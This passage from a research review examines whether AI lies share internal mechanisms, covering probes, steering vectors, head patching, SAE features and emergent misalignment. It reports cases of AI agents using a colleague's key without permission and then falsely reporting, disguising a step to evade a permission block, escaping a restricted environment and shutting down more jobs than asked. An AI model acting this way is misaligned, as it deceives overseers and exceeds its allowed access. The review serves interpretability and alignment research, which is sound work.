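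Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can also find the obvious ones. The instructed set is also an easier test, since a probe trained on it makes no errors. A direction that only partly matched the right one might still do very well on it.

Steering gave a different pattern. Luikham added or subtracted each vector at layers 19 to 32, and a language model scored the answers for deception from 0 to 100:

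| Prompt | Kind of lie | Aim of steering | No steering | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to lie | Fabrication | More | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to lie | Fabrication | Less | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Incentive to lie | Omission | More | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Incentive to lie | Omission | Less | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Told to be honest | Fabrication | More | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
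| Told to be honest | Omission | More | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| Told to deceive | Fabrication | Less | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to deceive | Omission | Less | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

For fabrication, the instructed vector worked better than the spontaneous one in every case, even on spontaneous lies. Omission was a partial exception. The spontaneous vector had a larger effect on spontaneous omissions, and the two vectors were about equally good at making an honest model leave things out.

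Llama rarely fabricated without an instruction, so a fall from 6.2 to 3.6 could be chance. Luikham therefore looked separately at the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6% of these answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous vector made 86.2% honest, compared with an average of 35% for random vectors. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the difference between the two lying vectors may come from only three answers. An answer counted as honest if its fabrication score fell below 50, so an evasive answer could also count as honest.

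The instructed vector is the difference between prompts that order deception and prompts that order honesty. Adding it may work much like adding an order to lie to the prompt, which could explain its strong effect on spontaneous prompts even if the two kinds of lie had no common cause. The spontaneous vector doesn't have this problem, because the prompts used to compute it all contain an incentive and none contains an order to lie. It still cut instructed fabrication from 91.0 to 37.8, which is the best evidence in the study that the two kinds of lie share a cause.

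All the vectors in the table come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Vectors built from the answers were worse at steering the model but better at detecting spontaneous lies. A probe trained and tested on the last prompt token detected these lies with an AUROC of only 0.604.

A vector can control lying even if it comes from a position where lies are hard to detect. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a shift of about 0.37 standard deviations between lies and honest answers if the scores are normally distributed. That shift is too small to classify a single prompt reliably, but averaging over 200 lies and 200 honest answers would estimate it to within about 0.1 standard deviations. Steering can then push the model much further along that direction than it would normally go.

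The cosines are harder to reconcile with a single lying direction. The vectors built from the answers had a cosine of about 0.5 between instructed and spontaneous lies (0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, with 0.011 expected by chance). The vectors from the last prompt token steered better, but their cosines at layer 35 were only 0.052 and 0.008. These vectors were close to orthogonal, yet each changed both kinds of lie. Luikham steered at earlier layers, where the vectors may have overlapped more.

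### An agent that hides what it did

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, October 2026) found a sharper split in a more realistic setting. The study gave language models simulated office tasks with tools, and some of the tasks tempted them to take unauthorised actions. In one episode, a 30-billion-parameter model called Muse Glimmer deployed software using a colleague's personal key. It then asked for permission as if it had not yet deployed the software, and when the colleague refused, it reported that the deployment could not proceed.

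The researchers trained a probe on the activations just before the report to predict whether the report would be false. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88 on held-out episodes, but steering Muse against the probe's direction did not reduce lying. The share of false reports went from 79% to 81%, and at the highest strength they tried, it rose from 73% to 84%. Steering with an ordinary difference of means at several layers mostly stopped the model from producing a report.

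They had more success with an honesty direction built differently. They sampled many reports from the same point in each episode and kept the 87 episodes that produced both honest and false reports. For each episode, they subtracted the average activation over the false reports from the average over the honest ones, then averaged these differences across episodes. The task and the history are the same in both averages, so they cancel out.

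Steering along this direction cut false reports from 67% to 45% compared with steering along a random direction of the same size. It worked equally well when Fayyazi and colleagues steered only the model's reasoning, but steering only the report made the text collapse into repetition. The effect appeared only with strong steering, and the steered reports were longer and sometimes garbled. In the episode with the colleague's key, the steered report disclosed the deployment but got the details wrong.

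The honesty direction had a cosine of −0.009 with the probe's direction, which Fayyazi and colleagues present as evidence that the direction that detects lies is not the one that controls them. But two probes trained on different parts of the data for the same lies also had a cosine of only −0.02 with each other, and a frozen probe of the same type scored only about 0.6 on new Muse episodes. The probe may have been too specific to its training data to show whether a direction that detects lies well would also control the lying.

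The honesty direction also worked on only one form of lie. The researchers had built it from cases like the deployment, in which the agent asks for permission after taking an unauthorised action. When they let other episodes continue after such an action, the agent rarely asked for permission, and its lies took other forms. Steering did not help in these episodes, and the share of false reports went from 48% to 60%. A new direction built from the continued episodes didn't help either, with 53% false reports both with and without it, so the first direction's failure to transfer doesn't fully explain the problem. This is evidence against a single control for all of Muse's false reports, even when they are all meant to hide a violation, though the test covered only one model and one method of building directions.

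### Readable directions that produce nonsense or the wrong behaviour

*Rift* reports a plainer failure to control lying in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Petr Nyoma computed a direction from the average difference between the activations for lies and honest answers, then added it while the model answered eight factual questions it normally got right. This produced no plausible false answers at any layer or strength. An initial count had treated every steered answer as a lie because none contained the correct word, but the model was giving answers like "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. At moderate strength, it said it wasn't sure. Subtracting the direction from lying responses did not restore the correct answer in any of the eight cases.

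Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be read from their activations but not changed by steering. However, the high transfer scores he cites come from probes on each activation's similarity to a set of neutral prompts, whereas he steered with a different direction, computed as a difference in raw activations. Steering towards honesty did have a small effect in the much older GPT-2, which he had fine-tuned to lie after a trigger word. It raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs.

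In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied made-up answers, which may be honest mistakes rather than lies. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about invented subjects, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and questions about real places. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated invented subjects from real ones, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented subjects. Adding the difference-of-means direction for invented subjects made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

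They compared this direction with one that promotes words typical of a refusal, such as "cannot", and found a cosine of −0.06. A second detecting direction, built from words that signal caution or confidence, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting and acting are separate computations. But it isn't surprising that recognising an invented country and refusing to answer have different directions, because a model can do either without the other. Comparing the directions for knowing an answer and denying that knowledge would be a closer match to lying.

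Their most useful result for other studies is that the cosine between a detecting and a controlling direction did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered, although they had hoped it would. A single vector could both detect and control whether the model put code-block markers around its output, yet a detector built from activations for the same behaviour was nearly orthogonal to the vector that controlled it. The two detectors for invented subjects were also nearly orthogonal to each other, with a cosine of 0.11.

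### Why reading and control can come apart

The two directions differ partly because a probe also cancels variation unrelated to lying. In the earlier example with formality, this turned the logistic regression probe 45 degrees away from the shift that lying caused, and the angle can be much larger. Suppose lying adds 1 to the first entry of the activations, while formality adds *n* to the first entry and *n*/10 to the second. A probe along (1, −10) scores every lie 1 and every honest answer 0, because *n* − 10 × *n*/10 = 0, but it is 84 degrees from the direction of lying, (1, 0). Steering along the probe would mostly change the second entry, which lying doesn't affect. A model can therefore have a single, simple representation of lying even if the cosine between a perfect detector and an effective steering vector is near zero.

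Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this explanation on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions

*w*<sub>λ</sub> ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>Δ*μ*

where Δ*μ* is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group and *I* is the identity matrix. When *λ* is small, the direction cancels unrelated variation, as (1, −10) does. As *λ* grows, it approaches the plain difference of means. In every model and for both properties, steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means than the ones that worked best for probing.

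This can explain why a trained probe makes a poor steering vector, but not why the differences of means in *Rift* and in Galeone's experiment failed too. The difference of means isn't always better for steering, either. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, it separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 on the measure of steering success, while an average of several probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight cases. Sometimes a direction that detects a property also controls it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a direction fitted to separate correct from wrong answers changed a Qwen model's results on new questions by 9.1 percentage points, and that random directions had no significant effect.

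A direction may also detect something that merely accompanies lying. Nyoma's lying prompts invited the model to play a fiction game, and names like "Snowfall" are what we would expect if the direction represented fiction. To test this, a researcher could build a fiction direction from honest answers given inside and outside a story, then remove it from the lying direction. They could then check whether the remainder still detects lies and whether it now produces plausible ones.

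Alternatively, the direction may represent a consequence of lying. Once the model has written that no guard failed, its activations may encode the conflict between that claim and the safety report. A probe could detect this conflict almost perfectly, but removing the direction would come too late to prevent the lie. This fits Luikham's finding that spontaneous lies are easy to detect in the answer but nearly undetectable just before it. One test is to insert the false sentence into a conversation where the model would have told the truth. If the probe responds just as strongly, the words of the lie are enough to trigger it without a decision to lie. A second test is to steer only the tokens before the false claim, and then only those after it starts. If the direction causes the lie, steering the earlier tokens should affect whether the model lies.

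Where steering is applied can matter even if the direction is right. Fayyazi and colleagues got the full effect by steering the reasoning and none by steering only the report, perhaps because the reasoning had already determined the report. Luikham applied every vector to all tokens, so those results concern where a vector comes from, not where it is applied. Separating the two effects would require applying vectors from each position at every position.

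Finally, the vector may be so strong that it damages the model before it changes the lie. At full strength, subtracting Luikham's answer-based vector for instructed fabrication raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 4.8 to 48. Subtracting the vector from the last prompt token raised it only to 7.3. Comparing the two vectors at the same nominal strength therefore exaggerates the difference between the token positions they come from.

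Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by giving every direction the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. Luikham's published figures allow a rough version of that comparison. The answer-based vector at half strength gives the model a perplexity of 8.0, similar to the prompt-based vector at full strength. At these strengths, the answer-based vector lowers the score for instructed fabrication from 91.0 to only 75.7, while the prompt-based vector lowers it to 6.9. The prompt-based vector's advantage therefore isn't explained only by its doing less damage to the model.

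### What a shared probe direction can predict

Probe transfer is a poor basis for predicting how deception would spread through training. In Luikham's experiment, the probe results suggest that spontaneous lies capture more of what instructed and spontaneous lies have in common, so training on spontaneous lies might be expected to spread more easily. The steering results for fabrication suggest the opposite. Adding the instructed vector raised the spontaneous score from 6.2 to 84.8, while adding the spontaneous vector to prompts that asked for honesty raised the score only from 0.4 to 22.4.

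A probe could also miss the spread while it was happening. Suppose fine-tuning on one kind of lie raised the first entry of the activations by 1 and the second by 0.1 on every prompt. If the first entry causes lying, the model would lie more everywhere, but the score of the probe along (1, −10) would change by 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. If fine-tuning instead lowered the second entry by 0.1 and left the first unchanged, the score would rise by 1 without any increase in lying. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction, which worked as a probe on every kind of data they tried but steered weakly and in the wrong direction, could mislead a developer in either way.

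Luikham's vectors for two kinds of lie were nearly orthogonal, yet each affected both kinds, so a low cosine does not make it safe to treat two kinds of lie as separate. Before training, it is better to measure how much a vector built from one kind of lie changes another kind, with side effects held at a fixed level and random vectors as a comparison. This measurement still assumes that training acts like adding the vector on every prompt, but training might change the model only on prompts like those in the training data.

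## Looking for shared features, attention heads and circuits

Probes and steering vectors work with the combined output of many parts of a model. Researchers have also looked for the individual parts, such as attention heads and SAE features, that a model uses when it lies. If switching off the same few heads stopped insincere compliments, concealed trades and deliberate test failures, this would be better evidence of a common mechanism than a probe that detects all three.

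### How to test whether a component matters

Activation patching means copying a component's output from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it to find where a model stores the truth of a statement. To study lying, researchers can run a model twice on the same question, telling it to be honest the first time and to lie the second, and copy a component's output from the first run into the second. If the model then tells the truth, the component carries enough information to restore the honest answer.

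To ablate a component, a researcher switches it off, usually by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the model still lies. She can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare which features are active during lies and honest answers. This comparison finds only correlations, so she has to suppress or amplify the features to test whether they affect lying.

Patching a component's output from an honest run into a lying run can make the model answer correctly even if the component plays no part in the choice to lie. Suppose a head's output encodes that the statement is true. Copying that output into a lying run on the same statement could make the model answer "True" by supplying the answer. Patching from an honest run on a false statement would reveal this, because the model would then answer "False" even though the statement it was given is true.

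Ablation can't supply an answer, but, like steering, it can make a model look honest just by stopping it from following the instruction to lie.

### Forty-six heads in an early Llama model

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, patched LLaMA-2-70b-chat while it judged whether simple statements were true or false. They used statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly with high confidence. They also wrote the start of each reply, such as "The statement is definitely", so that the model's next word would be "True" or "False".

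When a system prompt told the model to lie about scientific facts, it answered correctly only 2% of the time. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 with those from an honest run raised its accuracy to 63%. The researchers then tested the 320 heads in these layers on 50 statements, leaving one head out of the patch at a time. Only 46 of the heads lowered accuracy when left out. Patching just those 46, which make up 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific facts to 83%.

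The heads were chosen using one lying prompt and one topic, then tested on other prompts and topics. The table gives the accuracy after patching for four lying prompts. Each reply began with the same words. Without patching, accuracy was below 20% in every case.

| Instruction in the lying run | Scientific facts | Companies | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be a deceitful AI that always answers wrongly (used to choose the heads) | 83.0% | 72.1% | 40.2% |
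| Answer in a lying manner | 88.1% | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 88.7% | 97.7% | 61.4% |
| Answer in an inaccurate manner | 44.0% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| Honest run, for comparison | 96.2% | 98.4% | 81.1% |

Campbell and colleagues emphasise how well the heads carried over to new prompts, but patching worked much less well when the prompt asked for inaccurate answers instead of lies. The model's unpatched accuracy on scientific facts was 2.5% under both the "lying" and the "inaccurate" prompt, so stronger lying doesn't explain the difference. With a different opening to the reply, the gap in patching results was smaller but still large, at 98.1% for the "lying" prompt and 73.6% for the "inaccurate" one. So the role of these heads seems to depend on the instruction, even when both instructions ask for false answers about the same facts.

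Patching head outputs from lying runs into the honest run also had uneven effects. Outputs from the lying run used to choose the heads cut the honest model's accuracy on scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5%. Outputs from the "deceptive manner" run cut it only to 71.1%, even though patching honest outputs into that run had restored honesty well. For that prompt, the heads seem more important for keeping up the lie than for starting one.

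### From truth to its opposite

Campbell and colleagues also trained probes on individual heads to detect whether a statement was true. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained under an honest prompt also worked under a lying prompt, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many did much worse than chance, some with accuracy as low as 10%. The researchers suggest that the model first computes whether the statement is true and then reverses the result.

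The later probes may instead have been detecting the word the model was about to write. An honest model answers "True" to true statements and a lying one answers "False", so a probe that detected the upcoming word would give inverted results even if the model represented truth the same way in both cases. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart. One test that could separate them is to have the model answer A or B and randomly vary which letter means "true".

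*Interpretability of LLM Deception* extends this picture to 20 models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It divides instructed lying into three stages:

1. Activations under the honest and lying instructions move apart.
2. Activations for true and false statements separate.
3. The direction from false to true under the lying instruction rotates away from the one under the honest instruction, until in many models the two point in opposite directions.

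How far a model gets through the third stage reliably predicts whether it can lie when told to. Patching experiments showed that a small set of layers and heads, all within the third stage, cause the lies. Steering reduced lying effectively only when applied to layers in that stage.

The results are impressively consistent across models, but they cover only one kind of lie. The third stage may also be linked to the ability to lie partly because the rotation reflects the answer the model is about to give. If so, a model that fails to give wrong answers won't show the rotation. The interventions are better evidence that these layers matter, though they too might work by weakening the model's response to the instruction.

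A simple reversal also seems unlikely to explain every lie. Changing "True" to "False" reverses a judgement, but a trader who leaves an insider tip out of a report must choose what to omit, and a model that invents a statistic must produce a plausible number. These lies might share an early step with instructed true-or-false lies, such as deciding not to report the truth, but then depend on different components.

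### Preparing a lie before the reply begins

Huan and colleagues studied lies with more possible answers, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to lie when answering questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and converted its activations at each layer directly into predictions of the next word. This method, called the logit lens, shows which word the model would favour if it stopped computing at a given layer.

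At the question mark, the later layers favoured "Canberra". A few formatting tokens followed, marking the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. At one of these tokens, the later layers favoured false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and by the last one the model was predicting "Melbourne". The model also predicted its answer early when it told the truth, so this early prediction isn't specific to lying.

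The researchers then switched off parts of the model at the formatting tokens and had a language model rate the resulting lies, averaging over 200 examples. Switching off the small networks in groups of five layers, within roughly the first 15, made the model much worse at lying and often made it tell the truth. They traced the flow of information by blocking attention between particular tokens:

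- Around layer 10, the formatting tokens take in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
- Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the words that ask for a lie.
- Around layer 13, the final token before the reply reads the combined information.

The same interventions had much less effect when the model answered honestly. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the formatting tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying.

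But an honest answer to an easy question is a weak control. The model had already found "Canberra" by the end of the question, whereas to lie it had to combine the question with a further instruction and find a wrong but plausible city. Many honest tasks require similar work. If a researcher asked the model to name an Australian city that is *not* the capital, for example, "Sydney" would be a truthful answer. If switching off the same components also prevented that answer, their function would be more general than lying.

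Only a few attention heads had much effect on lying. The researchers searched for the head that reduced lying most when switched off, then the head that reduced it most when switched off along with the first, and so on. They used questions that the model almost always answered correctly by default and incorrectly when told to lie. When told to lie with 12 of its 1,024 heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers about as rarely as it did by default. Only a few heads had much effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct too, though they were in somewhat later layers.

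They report that switching off these heads also works in replies longer than one word. When they asked Llama for a made-up answer about Jeff Bezos, it described a cook from New Orleans known for his jambalaya. With 20 heads switched off, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. But this test still used a request for a falsehood, and heads that help the model read such a request might have no role in a spontaneous lie.

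### Lies and hallucinations

Huan and colleagues also compared lies with hallucinations, which are wrong answers given when the model is trying to answer correctly. They projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variation. Hallucinations were generally closer to true answers than to lies, and the groups became more distinct in deeper layers. We would expect this if the activations reflect whether the model is trying to answer correctly, but not if they reflect only whether the answer is false.

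However, the true answers and hallucinations both came from prompts that asked for correct answers, while the lies came from prompts that asked for false ones. The prompts alone could explain the similarity between the first two groups. Spontaneous lies would make a better comparison because their prompts wouldn't need to ask for a falsehood, so an instruction to lie couldn't explain any separation between those lies and honest mistakes.

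### Testing the same heads on another kind of lie

Neither Campbell's team nor Huan's tested whether heads found with instructed lies are also needed for concealed trades, sycophantic lies or sandbagging. A researcher could find the most important heads for two kinds of lie separately and count how many appear on both lists. If each kind depended on 12 heads chosen at random from 1,024, the two would share 12 × 12 / 1,024, or about 0.14 heads on average. An overlap of even three heads would be far more than expected by chance.

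Finding that two kinds of lie involve some of the same attention heads wouldn't be enough to show a shared mechanism for lying, because some heads have general functions, such as processing the system prompt. It would be more convincing if switching off the heads found with one kind of lie reduced the other kind without impairing performance on honest tasks with similarly complicated instructions. As with steering, the researcher would also need to check that the model wasn't just refusing or losing track of its role.

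### Features that change under an instruction to deceive

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for signs of lying in SAE features. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements with instructions to answer truthfully, with instructions to answer deceptively, and with no instructions about honesty. They then averaged each feature's activity under each prompt.

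In Llama, the average features under the truthful and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer. They changed much more under the deceptive prompt, especially in layers 10 to 16. Among the features that changed most, one at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt. Long and colleagues suggest that middle-layer features suppress the truth and later ones promote the false answer.

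They did not switch any features off, so they have no direct evidence for this sequence. The prompts also contained words such as "honest" and "dishonest", and the features may have responded to those instructions. The neutral prompt doesn't rule this out, because a model that is honest by default may process it much like a request for honesty.

On one set of varied claims, Llama still answered correctly about 30% of the time under the deceptive prompt. Long and colleagues averaged over the whole set, combining these correct answers with the successful lies. Separating the two, as Kumar did with his probes, would help show whether a feature tracks the instruction to lie or the false answer.

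### Secret Agenda

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features that already had labels related to deception. They used a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which political faction they belong to. The model is the secret leader of one faction and must persuade the other players to elect it. After five rounds of prewritten play, they ask which faction it belongs to. The rules forbid lying, but a newly elected president can pardon a liar. All 38 models lied at least once, though each was given only two to 30 trials.

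In Gemma 2, most of the relevant features stayed inactive during these lies, including ones labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only a feature related to secrecy was reliably active. The researchers then tried to control lying in Llama 3.3 70B by adjusting more than 100 features in a version of the game about snails and slugs. Even with deception features at their lowest setting, the leader of the slugs kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could control a topic.

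There were three partial exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three features together occasionally prevented lying, but left the text barely coherent.
- Amplifying a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies.
- Amplifying a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that didn't otherwise produce lies.

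The last exception might reflect a real link to lying, but when researchers test over 100 features in a small number of trials, a few effects are likely to appear by chance.

The negative result is also weaker than it appears. The model was instructed to play ruthlessly to win, and all the players know that some of them are hiding their roles, so a feature that represents deceiving someone in earnest could reasonably stay inactive during a bluff. Several features may also carry the same information, so suppressing one might not prevent the lie.

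DeLeeuw and colleagues consider their result with prompts about insider trading more positive. SAE features separated responses in which a Llama model made a trade from those in which it refused. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "securities market regulation", so they probably distinguish responses about carrying out a trade from refusals.

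### Deception features and claims of experience

Features with similar labels had a large effect in a different experiment on the same Llama model. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted the model to focus continuously on its own focus, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious, with an instruction to answer as honestly as possible. The model nearly always answered yes when they suppressed any of six features related to deception or role-play, and was much more likely to answer no when they amplified the features.

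If the claims of consciousness were role-play that depended on these features, we would expect the opposite. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the features may affect how honestly the model represents itself. They also applied the interventions to TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, where suppressing the features gave more truthful answers than amplifying them. This makes it less likely that the features affect only what the model says about consciousness.

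But neither test uses verified lies. Nobody knows which answer about consciousness is true, and developers train many models to deny being conscious, so suppressing the features may just weaken that trained response. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA may also be sincere, as they may have been in the earlier steering tests. The features could affect results on both tests by changing how readily the model gives a conventional answer, without controlling whether it contradicts its beliefs.

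Berg and colleagues changed the model's answer about consciousness with a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", but DeLeeuw and colleagues couldn't stop the lies in the game with a feature of the same name. A weak intervention doesn't seem to explain the failure, because DeLeeuw's team used settings from −1 to 1, a wider range than Berg's −0.6 to 0.6. The incentive to lie in the game may have been too strong for one feature to overcome, or the feature may affect how the model describes itself but have little to do with lying to win.

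### What a feature's label shows

A feature's label usually comes from a language model that reads the passages where the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. If those passages come from novels, court reports and articles about fraud, "deception" may describe their subject accurately, but the feature may not be active when the model itself deceives someone.

To tell these apart, researchers need to vary the subject of the text separately from the model's honesty:

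| | Text about deception | Text about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lies** | A false summary of a fraud trial | A false claim about a city |
| **Model is honest** | An accurate summary of a fraud trial | A true claim about a city |

A feature for the subject of deception should be active in the left column, and a feature for the model's own lying should be active in the top row. Many lies belong in the top right cell. For example, when a model falsely says it is a loyal snail, the sentence contains nothing about deception, so a feature for that subject should stay inactive. This could explain why so many labelled features were inactive in *The Secret Agenda*.

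A feature that helps to produce lies could also have an unrelated label. If it were most active in formal statements or sales copy, a language model labelling it would describe the style and miss its connection with lying, and a search by label would not find it. It is safer to choose features by their activity on verified lies, then test them on other kinds of lie and other subjects.

### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

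Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines this question in a much more capable model that had not been told to deceive. Earlier versions of the model took unauthorised actions while working on users' tasks. In one case, the model tried to get round a block on its permissions by disguising the step that would raise them. Huang, discussing the card in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, quotes its finding that "features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning, even when the model's written reasoning contained no explicit sign of such aims. An Anthropic researcher quoted by TechRadar described the model's strategic thinking as "often unspoken".

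If a feature for concealment is active when the model has written nothing about concealing anything, the wording of its reasoning can't fully explain the activation. This makes the finding more informative than the finding that features responded to an explicit request for deception. But disguised code is an example of concealment, so a feature could respond to it regardless of who wrote it. One control would be to have the model honestly review similar code by another programmer and check whether the same features are active.

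The evidence is also more directly about hidden actions than about lies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes other episodes from the card. In one, the model escaped a restricted environment, and in another, it shut down more evaluation jobs than a user had asked it to. Such actions can be reckless or secretive without involving a false statement.

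These features would be evidence of a common representation of lying only if the same individual features, not just different ones with similar labels, were active in several episodes and also when the model lied about something unrelated, such as the quality of a user's poem. Suppressing them should also make the model more likely to disclose what it did as an agent and to give its real opinion of the poem, without making it worse at either task.

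## Measuring whether narrow fine-tuning moves a model along a shared persona direction

Fine-tuning, unlike steering and patching, can test the training claim that teaching a model one kind of bad behaviour moves it along a direction shared by other kinds. Most of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated prompts. The bad behaviour in these experiments is mostly malice and harmful advice, so they test only indirectly whether lying spreads.

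### Insecure code and the security course

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

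In the most important control, the user asked for the insecure code as material for a security course. The assistant's replies were the same, but training on this version produced little of the broad misalignment, so the code alone can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what writing such code unasked implies about the assistant.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user said they needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong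 answers. Some of the resulting models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

The security-course result doesn't appear in every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the ordinary version, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one.

### Finding what moved

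Researchers look for the internal change by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on bad answers and another on good answers to the same kind of question.
2. Run both copies on prompts unrelated to the training data, and subtract the average activations of the good copy from those of the bad one.
3. Use this difference as a direction, or find the SAE features whose activity rose most.
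4. Add the direction to the original model and see whether it misbehaves.
5. Remove the direction from the activations of the bad copy and see whether it behaves better.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the bad answers while removing the direction from its activations throughout training, and see whether the misbehaviour still develops.
7. Repeat the last three steps with random directions, and check that the answers stay coherent.

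Subtracting the activation shift of the copy trained on good answers removes changes that come from the topic. Suppose training on bad medical advice shifts the average activation by (2, 3, 0), and training on good medical advice shifts it by (0, 3, 0). The difference is (2, 0, 0), because the change in the second entry comes from the medical topic and cancels.

The last two kinds of removal test different things. A model might need a direction to learn the bad behaviour but not to produce it later. In that case, removing the direction from the finished model would do little, even though removing it during training would have prevented the behaviour.

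A researcher can also build the direction without a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with persona vectors. Their method turns a plain-language description of a trait into contrasting system prompts, such as an evil one and a kind one. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can use such vectors to monitor a trait, or subtract them to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has strengthened. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along these vectors, and they offered this shift as an explanation of emergent misalignment.

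### A common direction for advice, but perhaps not for code

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known evidence for one common direction. They took a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding this difference to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from models trained on different data made them better aligned. Directions from differently trained models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Nadaf later compared three of the published models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. On his measure of how closely their activations had shifted in the same direction, they scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

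All three datasets contain people asking for advice and getting bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that this common format explained much of the similarity. They extracted directions from two 32-billion-parameter models after training on more varied data, including "unpopular tastes", in which the assistant expresses preferences such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content. Averaged over layers, the cosines were:

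| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

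A low cosine similarity doesn't by itself rule out a shared component, but Li and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. A small shared component can't explain that increase. This is good evidence that Soligo and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every kind of training data.

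The kind of task also affects behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment varies more between tasks than between subjects. For instance, a model trained to be a bad tutor tutors badly in many subjects, and it misbehaves more on tutoring prompts than a model trained to give bad critiques does. If lying spreads in the same way, a model trained to make false claims about one product in customer service might lie about other products more readily than about its own actions as an agent.

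### Persona features that rise after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for individual features instead of a single average direction. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activations rose most across nine misaligned models, then steered with each one. Ten of these had the strongest influence on misalignment.

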